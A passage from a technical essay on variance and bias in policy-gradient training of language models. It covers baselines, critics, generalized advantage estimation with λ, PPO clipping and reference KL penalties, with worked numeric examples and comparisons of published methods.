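and the baseline affects only the first factor. Dayan's two-action policy breaks the assumption badly.

With no baseline, half of all responses have an advantage of 1 and the rest have 0, so the mean squared advantage is 0.50. A constant baseline of 0.5, the overall success rate, makes every advantage 0.5 or −0.5 and reduces the mean square to 0.25. A better baseline is each prompt's true value, which is 0.9 for the easy prompt and 0.1 for the hard one. A correct answer to the easy prompt then has an advantage of 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9, so the mean square is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The hard prompt has the same mean square, with an advantage of 0.9 for a correct answer and −0.1 for a wrong one.

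The last result uses each prompt's true value, which is not known in advance. With four responses per prompt, a leave-one-out baseline estimates that value for each response as the mean reward of the other three. This estimate has a variance of 0.09/3 = 0.03, which raises the total variance from 0.09 to 0.12.

The variance of an averaged gradient is inversely proportional to the number of responses in the batch. When noise dominates the gradient, reaching the same precision therefore takes about 2.8 times as many responses with the constant baseline as with the true values, and a third more with the leave-one-out mean than with the true values. Most of the possible improvement comes from knowing roughly how hard each prompt is.

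A baseline is essential when the reward is learned from human preferences. Human comparisons determine only the differences between a reward model's scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit the data equally well. In the example, this would raise the mean squared advantage without a baseline from 0.50 to 110.5, but would not change the figures for baselines that shift by the same amount as the rewards.

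### How accurate a critic has to be

A critic estimates the true values from experience and makes errors. Write the reward as $R=V(s)+\epsilon$, where $s$ is the prompt and any partial response, and $\epsilon$ is the luck of the tokens still to come. Write the critic's prediction as $V(s)+\delta$. The error $\delta$ comes from earlier training, so it is independent of $\epsilon$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\hat V(s))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[\epsilon^2]+\mathbb{E}[\delta^2].$$

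A constant equal to the mean reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\bar R)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[\epsilon^2]+\mathrm{Var}_s\big(V(s)\big).$$

Randomness in the reward within each state adds the same amount to the mean squared advantage with either baseline, so a critic does better than a constant set to the mean value exactly when the critic's mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the true values between states. In the example, the true values are 0.9 and 0.1, each 0.4 from their mean, so their variance is 0.16. A critic with a mean squared error of 0.04 gives a mean squared advantage of 0.13, about as good as the leave-one-out mean of four. If the critic's error is 0.25, the mean squared advantage rises to 0.34, which is worse than with the constant 0.5.

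Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, derive the same boundary for PPO with λ = 1, where no bootstrapping distorts the return, and connect it to a quantity that a training run can log. Explained variance is the share of the variance in returns that the critic's predictions account for. With $P_A$ for the variance of the critic's error, $P_B$ for the variance of the true values and $N$ for the variance due to luck, they obtain

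$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-\hat V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}=\frac{P_B-P_A}{P_B+N}.$$

The sign of the explained variance therefore shows which side of the boundary the critic is on. Its size is harder to interpret. Even a perfect critic in the two-prompt example has an explained variance of only 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, because no critic can predict the luck. Explained variance also ignores constant offsets, so adding 0.5 to every prediction of that critic leaves it at 0.64 but raises the mean squared advantage from 0.09 to 0.34, unless the implementation recentres the advantages.

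In principle, a weighted average of the critic and the mean, with weight $P_A/(P_A+P_B)$ on the mean, would be a better baseline than either alone. Nobody can compute that weight, because the variances $P_A$ and $P_B$ depend on the unknown true values. Pan and colleagues' algorithm, EVPO, instead uses the critic when the explained variance in a batch is positive and the batch mean otherwise.

A constant is an easy opponent, and a critic that replaces a group baseline has to be more accurate. Before the first token, all responses to a prompt are in the same state, and a leave-one-out mean of four has an error variance of only 0.03 in the example. A critic must have an error variance below 0.03 there, where 0.16 was enough against the constant. Part-way through a response it has more to offer. Suppose that halfway through the hard prompt, one response in five has found an approach that works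 half the time, and the rest are certain to fail. The true values at that point are 0.5 and 0, with a variance of 0.04. A perfect critic would cut the mean squared advantage at that token to 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the leave-one-out mean, which cannot distinguish the two kinds of partial response. In general, for a group of $G$ responses, the critic wins at token $t$ when

$$P_A<\mathrm{Var}\big(V(x,y_{<t})\mid x\big)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)}{G-1}.$$

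Here that limit is 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07. Larger groups shrink the second term, so the case for a critic depends mostly on how well it can estimate the value of unfinished responses.

### Baselines that need no critic

Four baselines computed from sampled rewards are common in language-model training. The table gives their formulas and their results on the two prompts with groups of four. In the formulas, $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$.

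| Baseline | Formula | Responses generated per prompt | Mean squared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r^{(k)}$ over past rewards | 1 | 0.25 once the average settles at 0.5 |
| Greedy response (ReMax) | $r(x,\hat y)$, with $\hat y$ the greedy response | 2, one of them only for the baseline | 0.10 if the greedy response is right on the easy prompt and wrong on the hard one |
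| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | $\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j$ | 4 | 0.12 |
| Group mean (GRPO) | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} r_j$ | 4 | 0.0675, on a gradient three-quarters as large |

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) describes the moving average as a strong baseline that needs no parameters. It takes almost no computation, but it tracks only the general level of the rewards and does not account for how hard each prompt is. It also lags behind an improving policy. If the running average were 0.3 when the success rate was 0.5, the lag would add 0.04 to the mean squared advantage in the example.

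*ReMax* (Li, Xu et al., 2023) subtracts the reward of the greedy response, which the model produces by taking the most probable token at every step. The greedy response depends only on the prompt and the current parameters, so the gradient stays unbiased. In the example, this baseline does slightly better than a leave-one-out mean of four if the greedy response succeeds where the policy usually succeeds and fails where it usually fails. But when rewards are 0 or 1, the baseline can only be 0 or 1 too. On a prompt with a success rate of 0.5, the mean squared advantage is 0.50 in either case, twice what it would be with the true value as the baseline. If the greedy response to the easy prompt is wrong, nine out of ten sampled responses get an advantage of 1, and the mean square for that prompt is 0.90.

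The leave-one-out mean uses every sampled response both for its own gradient and in the baselines of the others. Ahmadian and colleagues consider it much more effective than the moving average, although it requires more sampling. Its mean squared advantage is $G/(G-1)$ times the figure obtained with the true value as the baseline. This gives 0.18 for groups of two, 0.12 for four and 0.096 for sixteen. Beyond about eight responses, a larger group hardly improves the baseline, although it still averages the gradient over more responses.

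Generation takes time, so it also helps to compare the methods at a fixed number of generated responses. With four responses, RLOO averages four gradient terms, each with variance 0.12, which gives a variance of 0.03. ReMax has two usable terms of variance 0.10, which gives 0.05, and the moving average has four of variance 0.25, which gives 0.0625. These figures use the same assumption about scores as before, and they ignore the benefit of spreading responses over more prompts, which favours the methods that need only one or two responses per prompt.

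GRPO's group mean includes the response that it judges, which breaks the independence condition. The damage is slight. Rearranging the advantage gives

$$r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_j r_j=\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)r_i-\frac1G\sum_{j\ne i}r_j=\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)\Big(r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j\Big).$$

The group-mean advantage is the leave-one-out advantage multiplied by $1-1/G$. Wei and colleagues show that the expected gradient is therefore $(1-1/G)$ times the true gradient, so it is shorter but has the same direction. The factor is 0.75 for groups of four and 0.94 for groups of sixteen. It also explains the low value of 0.0675 in the table, because it shrinks the noise along with the signal. Dividing by 0.75² corrects for this and gives 0.12. In training, a slightly larger learning rate compensates for the shorter gradient, and common optimisers such as AdamW are largely insensitive to the gradient's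 length anyway.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the direction of the update. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a large group, this multiplies the gradient of a prompt with success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The factor is 3.3 for both prompts in the example, so their relative weights stay the same. It would be only 2 for a prompt with a success rate of 0.5, and about 10 for one with a success rate of 0.99. Training therefore puts more weight on prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong than it would if it maximised average reward. Pan and colleagues say that the division leaves the gradient's direction unchanged, which is fair for one prompt but not for a batch of different ones.

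Small groups limit this effect because their responses often all earn the same reward, which makes every advantage zero with or without the division. For groups of four, this happens 66% of the time on each of the two prompts. Wei and colleagues consider the reweighting worse with continuous rewards, where the standard deviations of groups can differ by orders of magnitude. This matters for preference rewards because a group whose scores differ only in the second decimal place gets the same total weight as one with clearly better and worse responses. The Dr. GRPO variant subtracts the group mean but omits the division.

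### Variance grows with the length of the response

Baselines act on the reward part of the gradient estimate. The score part grows with every token, and Wei and colleagues prove a bound on how fast. Take a response of $H$ tokens whose final reward lies between 0 and 1 whatever its length, and suppose that $\mathbb{E}\|s_t\|^2\le C$ for every token. The squared length of the total score is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{H}s_t\Big\|^2=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\|s_t\|^2+2\sum_{j<t}\mathbb{E}\big[s_j^\top s_t\big].$$

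For $j<t$, the earlier tokens already determine $s_j$, while $s_t$ averages to zero given those tokens. Every cross term therefore vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_j^\top s_t\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[s_j^\top\,\mathbb{E}[s_t\mid x,y_{<t}]\big]=0.$$

What remains is at most $CH$. Since $R^2\le 1$,

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(R\sum_t s_t\Big)\le\mathbb{E}\Big[R^2\Big\|\sum_t s_t\Big\|^2\Big]\le CH.$$

Averaging over a batch of $B$ independent responses divides the bound by $B$. The bound is 16 times as high at the 65,536-token limit Wei and colleagues set for their agents as at the 4,096-token limit in their mathematics runs, so keeping it level would take 16 times as many responses per update. A good baseline lowers the bound by a fixed factor. On the earlier assumption about scores, cutting the mean squared advantage from 0.50 to 0.09 offsets about a 5.6-fold increase in response length.

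The result is an upper bound, and actual variance may grow more slowly, for example when the policy is nearly certain about most tokens in a long response. The bound also relies on the total reward staying bounded as $H$ grows. If an agent collects a bounded reward at every step and the total can grow with $H$, the same argument gives a bound proportional to $H^3$. RLHF lies between these cases when an implementation puts the KL penalty in the reward, because the summed log-ratio can also grow with length, although β is usually small. The proof still holds with a fixed baseline between 0 and 1 for each prompt, but Wei and colleagues say that it does not cover group baselines, bootstrapping, or losses that average over responses of different lengths.

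### The Optimal Token Baseline

The group mean treats all responses to a prompt as equally noisy. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, return to the weighted average of Weaver and Tao and adapt it to long responses. They argue that the total score of a response is the wrong weight for its individual tokens, since a response can be predictable for hundreds of tokens and erratic afterwards. Their baseline for position $t$ weights each response by the squared scores it has accumulated up to that point,

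$$b_t=\frac{\sum_i R_i\,W_t^{(i)}}{\sum_i W_t^{(i)}},\qquad W_t=\sum_{j\le t}\|s_j\|^2,$$

when the reward comes only at the end. Suppose a correct response has accumulated a weight of 2 and a wrong one a weight of 6. The baseline is 0.25, where a plain mean would give 0.5, and the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25. The noisier response gets the smaller advantage, which reduces the weighted sum of squares from 2 to 1.5.

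Computing $\|s_j\|^2$ exactly would take a backward pass through the network for every token. The paper replaces it with the squared gradient with respect to the network's final outputs before they become probabilities, which depends only on the probabilities themselves:

$$\hat w_t=1-2\,\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2.$$

A response's weight comes mainly from its unlikely tokens. If the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, sampling the likely one adds 0.02 to the weight and sampling the unlikely one adds 1.62.

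Yingru Li and colleagues show that the value function would be the optimal token-level baseline if scores at different positions were unrelated and if the size of a token's score depended only on the text before it. They regard both conditions as false for large language models. Their own baseline relies on other approximations, so it is "optimal" only for a simplified objective. They assume that gradients at different positions in a response point in similar directions, and that all responses to a prompt have about the same total squared score over their remaining tokens. Even under these assumptions, the derivation gives a mixture of the weighted baseline and the plain group mean, with the plain mean dominating early in a response. They keep only the weighted part. The second assumption fits poorly with an example they plot, in which, of four responses, the one with the largest accumulated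 weight at token 100 has the smallest by token 600. The weighted average also includes the response being judged. With the plain mean, this only scales the gradient down, but here the response's own score also affects the weights, so that argument no longer holds.

The training results are nonetheless strong. The team trained 7B and 8B Qwen base models on mathematics problems with checkable answers, with one update per batch and groups of 16. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 8B model's best score was 30.3% with the new baseline, 25.3% with GRPO and 24.4% with RLOO. When the 7B model could write and run code over several turns, the scores were 28.1%, 18.5% and 20.1%, in the same order. Groups of four performed about as well as groups of 32, with 66% fewer generated tokens in the single-turn task and 68% fewer in the task with code.

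Weighting whole responses by their total squared score, without the token-level refinement, reached 30.1% on the same single-turn test, so nearly all of the gain on that test came from the classical formula. The refinement made more difference on the 2024 competition, where the results were 37.3% with it and 33.1% without it. An earlier method that weights each response by its length did less well. That method assumes longer responses have higher total squared scores, but the team found that the longer responses in a group tended to have lower ones. The main comparison shows that a better critic-free baseline can matter a good deal in long reasoning tasks, but it includes no method with a learned critic, so it doesn't show how a well-trained one would compare.

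### Effects that variance does not capture

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the baseline with the least noisy gradient does not always lead to the best learning. In ordinary stochastic optimisation, progress depends on the curvature of the loss and the noise in the gradient. In reinforcement learning, the policy also determines the data, so an unlucky update changes which actions the next batch will contain. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei and colleagues, 2023) summarises the earlier finding as showing that a higher-variance baseline can sometimes lead to a better result by keeping the policy from committing too early.

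Mei and colleagues analyse the effect of a baseline on natural policy gradient, which in their setting divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0.8, each has a probability of 0.5, and the policy samples the worse one. Without a baseline, the parameter that controls that action rises by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times the learning rate, because the reward is positive. With the expected reward of 0.9 as the baseline, it falls by 0.2 times the learning rate. If unlucky sampling has raised the worse action's probability to 0.99, each further sample of it still raises its parameter by about 0.81 times the learning rate without a baseline. With the expected reward, now 0.802, as the baseline, the parameter falls by about 0.002 times the learning rate.

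Mei and colleagues review an earlier theorem showing that the version without a baseline has a positive probability of never reaching the best action. They prove that the version with the true expected reward as its baseline reaches that action with probability 1, given suitable control of the learning rate, and that its expected shortfall decreases in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive. Lower variance cannot explain the result, since the probability in the denominator can approach zero, which makes the variance unbounded in both versions.

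These theorems concern small problems with a separate parameter for every action, and the proof requires the exact expected reward, which a critic or a group mean only approximates. A language model also starts from extensive pretraining, and RLHF usually uses a different optimiser. The mechanism still applies to REINFORCE when reward-model scores are mostly positive, because sampled responses then tend to become more likely whether they are good or bad. Subtracting even a rough baseline stops this, which may explain part of the practical benefit of baselines that the mean squared advantage does not measure.

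## Theory: what bootstrapping and clipping add, and the bias they bring

A critic used only as a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but PPO usually also uses it for bootstrapping, which replaces some of the observed reward with the critic's prediction at a later token. Bootstrapping can remove far more noise than a baseline, but errors in the critic then bias the gradient. Clipping also introduces bias, because it drops some tokens from the gradient to make repeated updates on one batch safer.

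### Generalized advantage estimation

Write $\hat V_t$ for the critic's prediction just before token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens, and $r_t$ for the reward on that token. No reward remains after the last token, so $\hat V_{T+1}=0$. The temporal-difference error

$$\delta_t=r_t+\hat V_{t+1}-\hat V_t$$

measures how much the expected outcome changes when token $t$ appears. If the critic puts the chance of success at 0.5 before a token and 0.7 after it, then $\delta_t=0.2$. In a sum of $k$ successive errors, the predictions in between cancel:

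$$\hat A_t^{(k)}=\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\delta_{t+l}=r_t+\dots+r_{t+k-1}+\hat V_{t+k}-\hat V_t.$$

This estimate uses $k$ observed rewards and leaves the rest to the critic. Two years before PPO, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed an average of all these estimates with geometrically declining weights. With no discounting, it is

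$$\hat A_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{k-1}\hat A_t^{(k)}=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l},$$

where the temporal-difference errors after the last token count as zero.

The two extremes are

$$\lambda=0:\;\;\hat A_t=r_t+\hat V_{t+1}-\hat V_t,\qquad\qquad \lambda=1:\;\;\hat A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}r_k-\hat V_t.$$

At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, as in the version of REINFORCE that Lee and colleagues used at Google. At λ = 0 the advantage estimate depends almost entirely on the critic, since most tokens have no reward apart from a small KL penalty.

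The term $-\hat V_t$ is harmless at any λ because it depends only on the text before token $t$. The later predictions depend on token $t$ itself, so they are not a valid baseline. To see what they do, write $\hat V_t=V_t+e_t$, where $V_t$ is the true value and $e_t$ is the critic's error. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\hat A_t=\hat A_t^{\text{perfect}}-e_t+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}e_{t+k},$$

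where $\hat A_t^{\text{perfect}}$ is the estimate that a perfect critic would produce. The error $-e_t$ drops out of the expected gradient, but the sum can bias it. The bias vanishes if λ = 1, if the critic is right, or if its later errors do not depend on which token the policy picked.

Suppose the word "therefore" raises the critic's prediction by 0.2 without making the answer any more likely to be correct, and that this error lasts for 50 tokens. The word's advantage is then too high by $0.2\,(1-\lambda^{50})$, so training with λ below 1 makes the word more common even though it doesn't help. The excess is 0.2 at λ = 0, 0.18 at λ = 0.95, 0.01 at λ = 0.999 and zero at λ = 1.

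A critic error that is the same everywhere can also do damage, because it affects the decision to stop. Suppose the critic's predictions for unfinished responses are all 0.2 too low. At λ = 0.95, the estimated return for a token that continues the response is then almost 0.2 too low when many tokens follow. The estimate for a token that ends the response is unaffected, so the policy learns to stop early. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) saw responses shorten sharply when the critic started as a copy of a reward model, which tends to score unfinished text low. They blame inflated advantages on early tokens. But by the analysis above, an offset shared by every possible token at a position cancels in expectation, so low predictions at later positions are the more likely cause.

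Schulman, Moritz and their co-authors consider bias a more serious problem than variance. More samples reduce variance, but a biased gradient can lead to a policy that is not even a local optimum, however much data the training run collects.

### A 100-token response

Suppose a 100-token response earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and token 50 alone decides the result, with even odds. The true value is then 0.5 until token 50 is chosen and 1 or 0 afterwards. The sum of the squared advantages over the response is a rough measure of noise. It is proportional to the gradient's mean square if the tokens' scores (the gradients of their log-probabilities) have similar sizes and unrelated directions.

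With a baseline of 0.5 for the whole prompt, all 100 tokens receive an advantage of 0.5 or −0.5, and the squared advantages sum to 25. A perfect critic at λ = 1 gives the same advantages to the first 50 tokens and zero to the rest, because by then it predicts the result exactly. This halves the sum to 12.5. At λ = 0, only token 50 has a nonzero advantage, because no other token changes the prediction, and the sum is 0.25. All three methods give the same expected gradient, but bootstrapping from a perfect critic makes this measure of noise 100 times smaller than with the prompt-level baseline.

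Now suppose that the critic predicts 0.5 until the last token, whatever the response contains.

| Method | Sum of squared advantages | Advantage of token 50 after a success | Advantage of token 100 after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level baseline | 25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Perfect critic, λ = 1 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Perfect critic, λ = 0.95 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Perfect critic, λ = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
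| Late critic, λ = 1 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Late critic, λ = 0.95 | 2.6 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Late critic, λ = 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

At λ = 0 all the credit moves to token 100, which had no effect on the result. The sum of squares is as low as with a perfect critic, but the policy learns nothing, because the credit for token 100 averages to zero over many responses. Low variance in the advantages therefore doesn't show that bootstrapping is working. At λ = 1 the deciding token keeps its full advantage, and the late critic does no worse than the prompt-level baseline.

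The usual setting, λ = 0.95, falls between these cases. The deciding token receives about 8% of its proper credit, and the sum of squares falls to about a tenth of its value at λ = 1. Noise matters relative to the squared length of the expected gradient, so reaching the same relative precision would take about 17 times as many responses as at λ = 1. The late critic also distorts the balance between tokens, so if success depended equally on tokens 10 and 90, token 90 would get about 60 times as much credit as token 10.

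Bootstrapping can help even when the critic is imperfect. If the critic's prediction changes ten tokens after the token that decides the outcome, that token keeps 60% of its credit at λ = 0.95. With a delay of 20 tokens, it keeps 36%. At λ = 0, it keeps none, even if the delay is only one token.

The example puts all the luck into one token, which exaggerates the benefit of λ = 0. Yuan and colleagues write the variance of an advantage as a sum of the variances of the temporal-difference errors, each multiplied by $\lambda^{2l}$ for an error $l$ tokens ahead, plus covariances that are zero for a perfect critic. If each of the 100 tokens contributed luck with variance $v$, the first token's advantage would have variance $100v$ at λ = 1, about $10v$ at λ = 0.95 and $v$ at λ = 0.

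### How fast the final reward fades

When the reward comes only at the end, its weight in the advantage of token $t$ is $\lambda^{T-t}$. At λ = 0.95, this weight is 0.31 for the first token of a 24-token response, the length in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks. It falls to about 0.006 for a token 100 places before the end and about $5\times10^{-23}$ for one 1,000 places before it. The remaining weight falls on the critic's predictions, with half of the total weight on the next 14 tokens or so.

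The decay does no harm if those predictions are accurate. A perfect critic's prediction reflects the result as soon as the deciding token is generated, so earlier tokens don't need a direct signal from the final reward. If the critic is inaccurate, early tokens in a long response receive almost no information about whether the response succeeded.

According to Yuan and colleagues, the habit of setting λ to 0.95 comes from simulated robots and Atari games. In those settings an agent collects rewards throughout an episode, so the total is noisy, and many rewards arrive soon after the actions that earned them. In Schulman, Moritz and colleagues' robot experiments, the best values were between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on the task, and λ = 0 was too biased to work well. For standing up from the ground, 0.96 and 1 gave roughly the same results. These results don't show that 0.95 is right for a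 single score at the end of a long text. In DeepSeek's comparison, PPO did considerably worse on mathematics with its usual λ than with a tuned one, which suggests that 0.95 is often the wrong choice there.

The choice of λ can also slow the critic's own training. Common PPO code fits the critic to $\hat V_t+\hat A_t$, which for a final reward $R$ equals

$$\lambda^{T-t}R+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}\hat V_{t+k}.$$

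If the critic predicts 0.5 everywhere and λ is 0.95, its target at the start of a 1,000-token response is 0.5 whether the response succeeded or failed. Only the last few dozen tokens have informative targets, and the critic needs many batches to propagate the result back to earlier tokens. With λ = 1, the target is $R$ at every token.

Yuan and colleagues therefore use λ = 1 to train the critic and λ = 0.95 to compute the policy's advantages, a method they call decoupled GAE. This partly restores the original design, in which Schulman, Moritz and their co-authors fitted the critic to full returns. They also tried targets based on λ and noticed no difference, but their robot tasks did not have the problem of a single distant reward.

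Yuan and colleagues also argue that training the critic with a different λ from the policy adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation removes the baseline $-\hat V_t$ but leaves the critic's later predictions in the return, so the gradient at λ = 0.95 is still biased if those predictions are wrong. Using separate values of λ reduces this bias only by making the critic more accurate.

### Fitting λ to the length of the response

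A fixed λ makes the advantage depend on roughly the next $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens, which is 20 tokens at 0.95. This is most of a short answer but a tiny part of a long chain of reasoning. Some of the same researchers at ByteDance, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, make this range a fixed share α of the response length $l$:

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}=\alpha l,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

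They set α = 0.05. A 1,000-token response then has λ = 0.98 and a range of 50 tokens, and a 10,000-token response has λ = 0.998 and a range of 500. Responses shorter than 400 tokens get a λ below 0.95, so they rely more on the critic than before. They argue that a fixed λ leaves short responses with too much variance and long ones with too much bias.

Wei and colleagues show that, under this rule, the final reward's weight at the first token of a long response approaches $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length. For α = 0.05 this is about $2\times10^{-9}$, so the early tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic. The rule does allow more time for the critic's prediction to change after a decisive step. If the prediction changes 500 tokens later in a 10,000-token response, the step still keeps about 37% of its credit.

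With larger values of α, the critic again serves as little more than a baseline. Wei and colleagues tested 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, which give the final reward a weight of at least 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51 respectively. The formula fails when $\alpha l$ is below 1, which for α = 0.05 means responses shorter than 20 tokens. In their simulated control tasks, Wei and colleagues set λ to zero in such cases.

Length-adaptive λ could bias the gradient even if the critic is perfect. With a fixed λ, a perfect critic's later temporal-difference errors average to zero. If failed responses tend to be longer, a length-adaptive λ gives their errors larger weights than those of successful responses, and the average may no longer be zero. The effect is probably small compared with the errors of a real critic.

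### What clipping does to the gradient

For one token, the gradient of PPO's clipped objective $L_t$ depends on the advantage and on $\rho_t$, the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under the policy that generated it:

$$\nabla_\theta L_t=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }\hat A_t>0\text{ and }\rho_t>1+\varepsilon,\\0&\text{if }\hat A_t<0\text{ and }\rho_t<1-\varepsilon,\\\rho_t\,\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

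The table shows the multiplier $\rho_t\hat A_t$ for a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it, with ε = 0.2.

| Current probability | Ratio | Multiplier if the advantage is +1 | Multiplier if the advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

Clipping removes a good token's own gradient once its probability rises above 0.12, and a bad token's once its probability falls below 0.08. If updates for other tokens have raised a bad token's probability to 0.15, its gradient still pushes it down. Schulman and colleagues call the objective pessimistic in the PPO paper because it ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective.

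The same ε limits increases in probability more tightly for rare tokens than for common ones. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability cannot exceed 1, while a token at 0.001 reaches that limit at 0.0012. Clipping can therefore hold back unlikely but useful tokens and reduce the variety of the output. To counter this, *VAPO* follows DAPO, an earlier critic-free method, in raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 while keeping the lower one at 0.8.

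On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so PPO's gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with the same advantages. Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in code in *A2C is a special case of PPO*, which compares PPO with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy gradient with a critic and no clipping. The two algorithms produced identical networks after 3,000 steps of training to balance a pole on a cart. For this comparison, they gave PPO the same optimiser and learning rate as A2C, set λ to 1, turned off PPO's rescaling of advantages and its limit on changes to the critic, and made one update on each whole batch.

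Even with one pass over the data, the equivalence does not hold if the implementation splits the batch. The plain PPO that Yue, Yuan and their co-authors used for comparison sampled 8,192 responses and divided them into minibatches of 512, so it made 16 updates in a single pass. The last 15 used text from an earlier version of the policy.

On those later updates, even the unclipped objective is only approximate. The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for the changed probability of one token but not for the changed probability of the text before it, and the advantages still describe the old policy. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.01, the product would be about 21,000, and a few responses could dominate the batch. PPO's per-token ratios avoid this variance but introduce a bias, which clipping keeps small by discouraging large policy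 changes. Clipping also adds another bias, because it removes the gradient contributions of some tokens that should be included.

### How much of PPO's success comes from clipping

In Schulman and colleagues' robotics tests, clipping scored 0.82 at ε = 0.2, 0.76 at ε = 0.1 and 0.70 at ε = 0.3. KL penalties towards the old policy scored between 0.62 and 0.74. With no limit on the update, the score was −0.39, worse than a random policy, mainly because training went badly wrong on one task.

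These results are good evidence that making several updates per batch requires some limit on how far the policy moves. They are weaker evidence that clipping is the best way to limit it, since the choice of ε mattered about as much as the choice between clipping and a penalty. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also supports the need for a limit. In its tests, A2C and REINFORCE stayed close to the old policy with one pass over each batch but collapsed with five passes and, much later, with two.

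Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that clipping explains less of PPO's success than commonly assumed. OpenAI's PPO code contained nine techniques that the PPO paper barely described or left out, including rescaled rewards, a limit on changes to the critic's predictions, and a declining learning rate. The team added and removed these techniques in both PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which sets an explicit limit on the KL divergence between successive policies. The scores below are average rewards on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, each from at least 80 trained agents.

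| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra techniques | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with them | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping, with its own choice of extra techniques | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The extra techniques improved PPO by 17% to 20%. Without them, PPO was slightly worse than TRPO on Walker2d and somewhat better on Hopper and Humanoid. Removing clipping reduced performance by 13% on Walker2d and 6% on Hopper, and made no clear difference on Humanoid.

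The two teams tuned their unclipped versions differently, which can explain the apparent conflict with the score of −0.39 in the PPO paper. Schulman and colleagues varied only the settings of the limit itself, while Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and combination of techniques. Their unclipped version still made ten passes over each batch, but its best learning rates for the policy were roughly four to eight times lower than those of ordinary PPO. The smaller steps provided much of the restraint on policy changes that clipping normally provides. The comparison also somewhat favours the unclipped version, because the search chose its combination of techniques while ordinary PPO used a standard set.

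Clipping does not strictly enforce its interval either. On Humanoid, the largest ratios consistently exceeded 1 + ε, although the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. The first step is unclipped and can already move a ratio outside the interval. Once the ratio of a token with positive advantage passes 1 + ε, that token's gradient is zero and does not reduce the ratio, while updates for other tokens keep changing the shared parameters.

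All of these experiments used small networks and simulated robots, so the percentages are weak evidence about language models. But the problem of attribution applies there too. If a PPO implementation rescales advantages and limits changes to the critic, and the REINFORCE implementation it is compared with does neither, we can't tell from the difference in their scores how much clipping contributed.

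### Why the reference penalty does not limit each update

When the KL penalty towards the reference model is part of the reward, it cannot limit repeated updates on the same batch, because it stays fixed while the policy changes. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every penalty is zero. If four updates on the first batch raise a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the penalty stays at zero throughout. In the next batch, the penalty for that token is β × log 4, which is only 0.07 at β = 0.05.

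Recomputing the penalty at every update would not fully solve the problem, because the penalty measures distance from the reference model rather than from the old policy that generated the batch. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the old policy gives it 0.4, an update that moves it back to 0.1 reduces the penalty. But the ratio of the new probability to the old one is then 0.25, far outside PPO's clipping interval, and the advantages estimated from the old batch may no longer be accurate.

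A much larger β would make the policy change more slowly, but it would also change which policy is best. The reference penalty may still make training on older samples more stable, as it did in Shah and colleagues' arithmetic runs.

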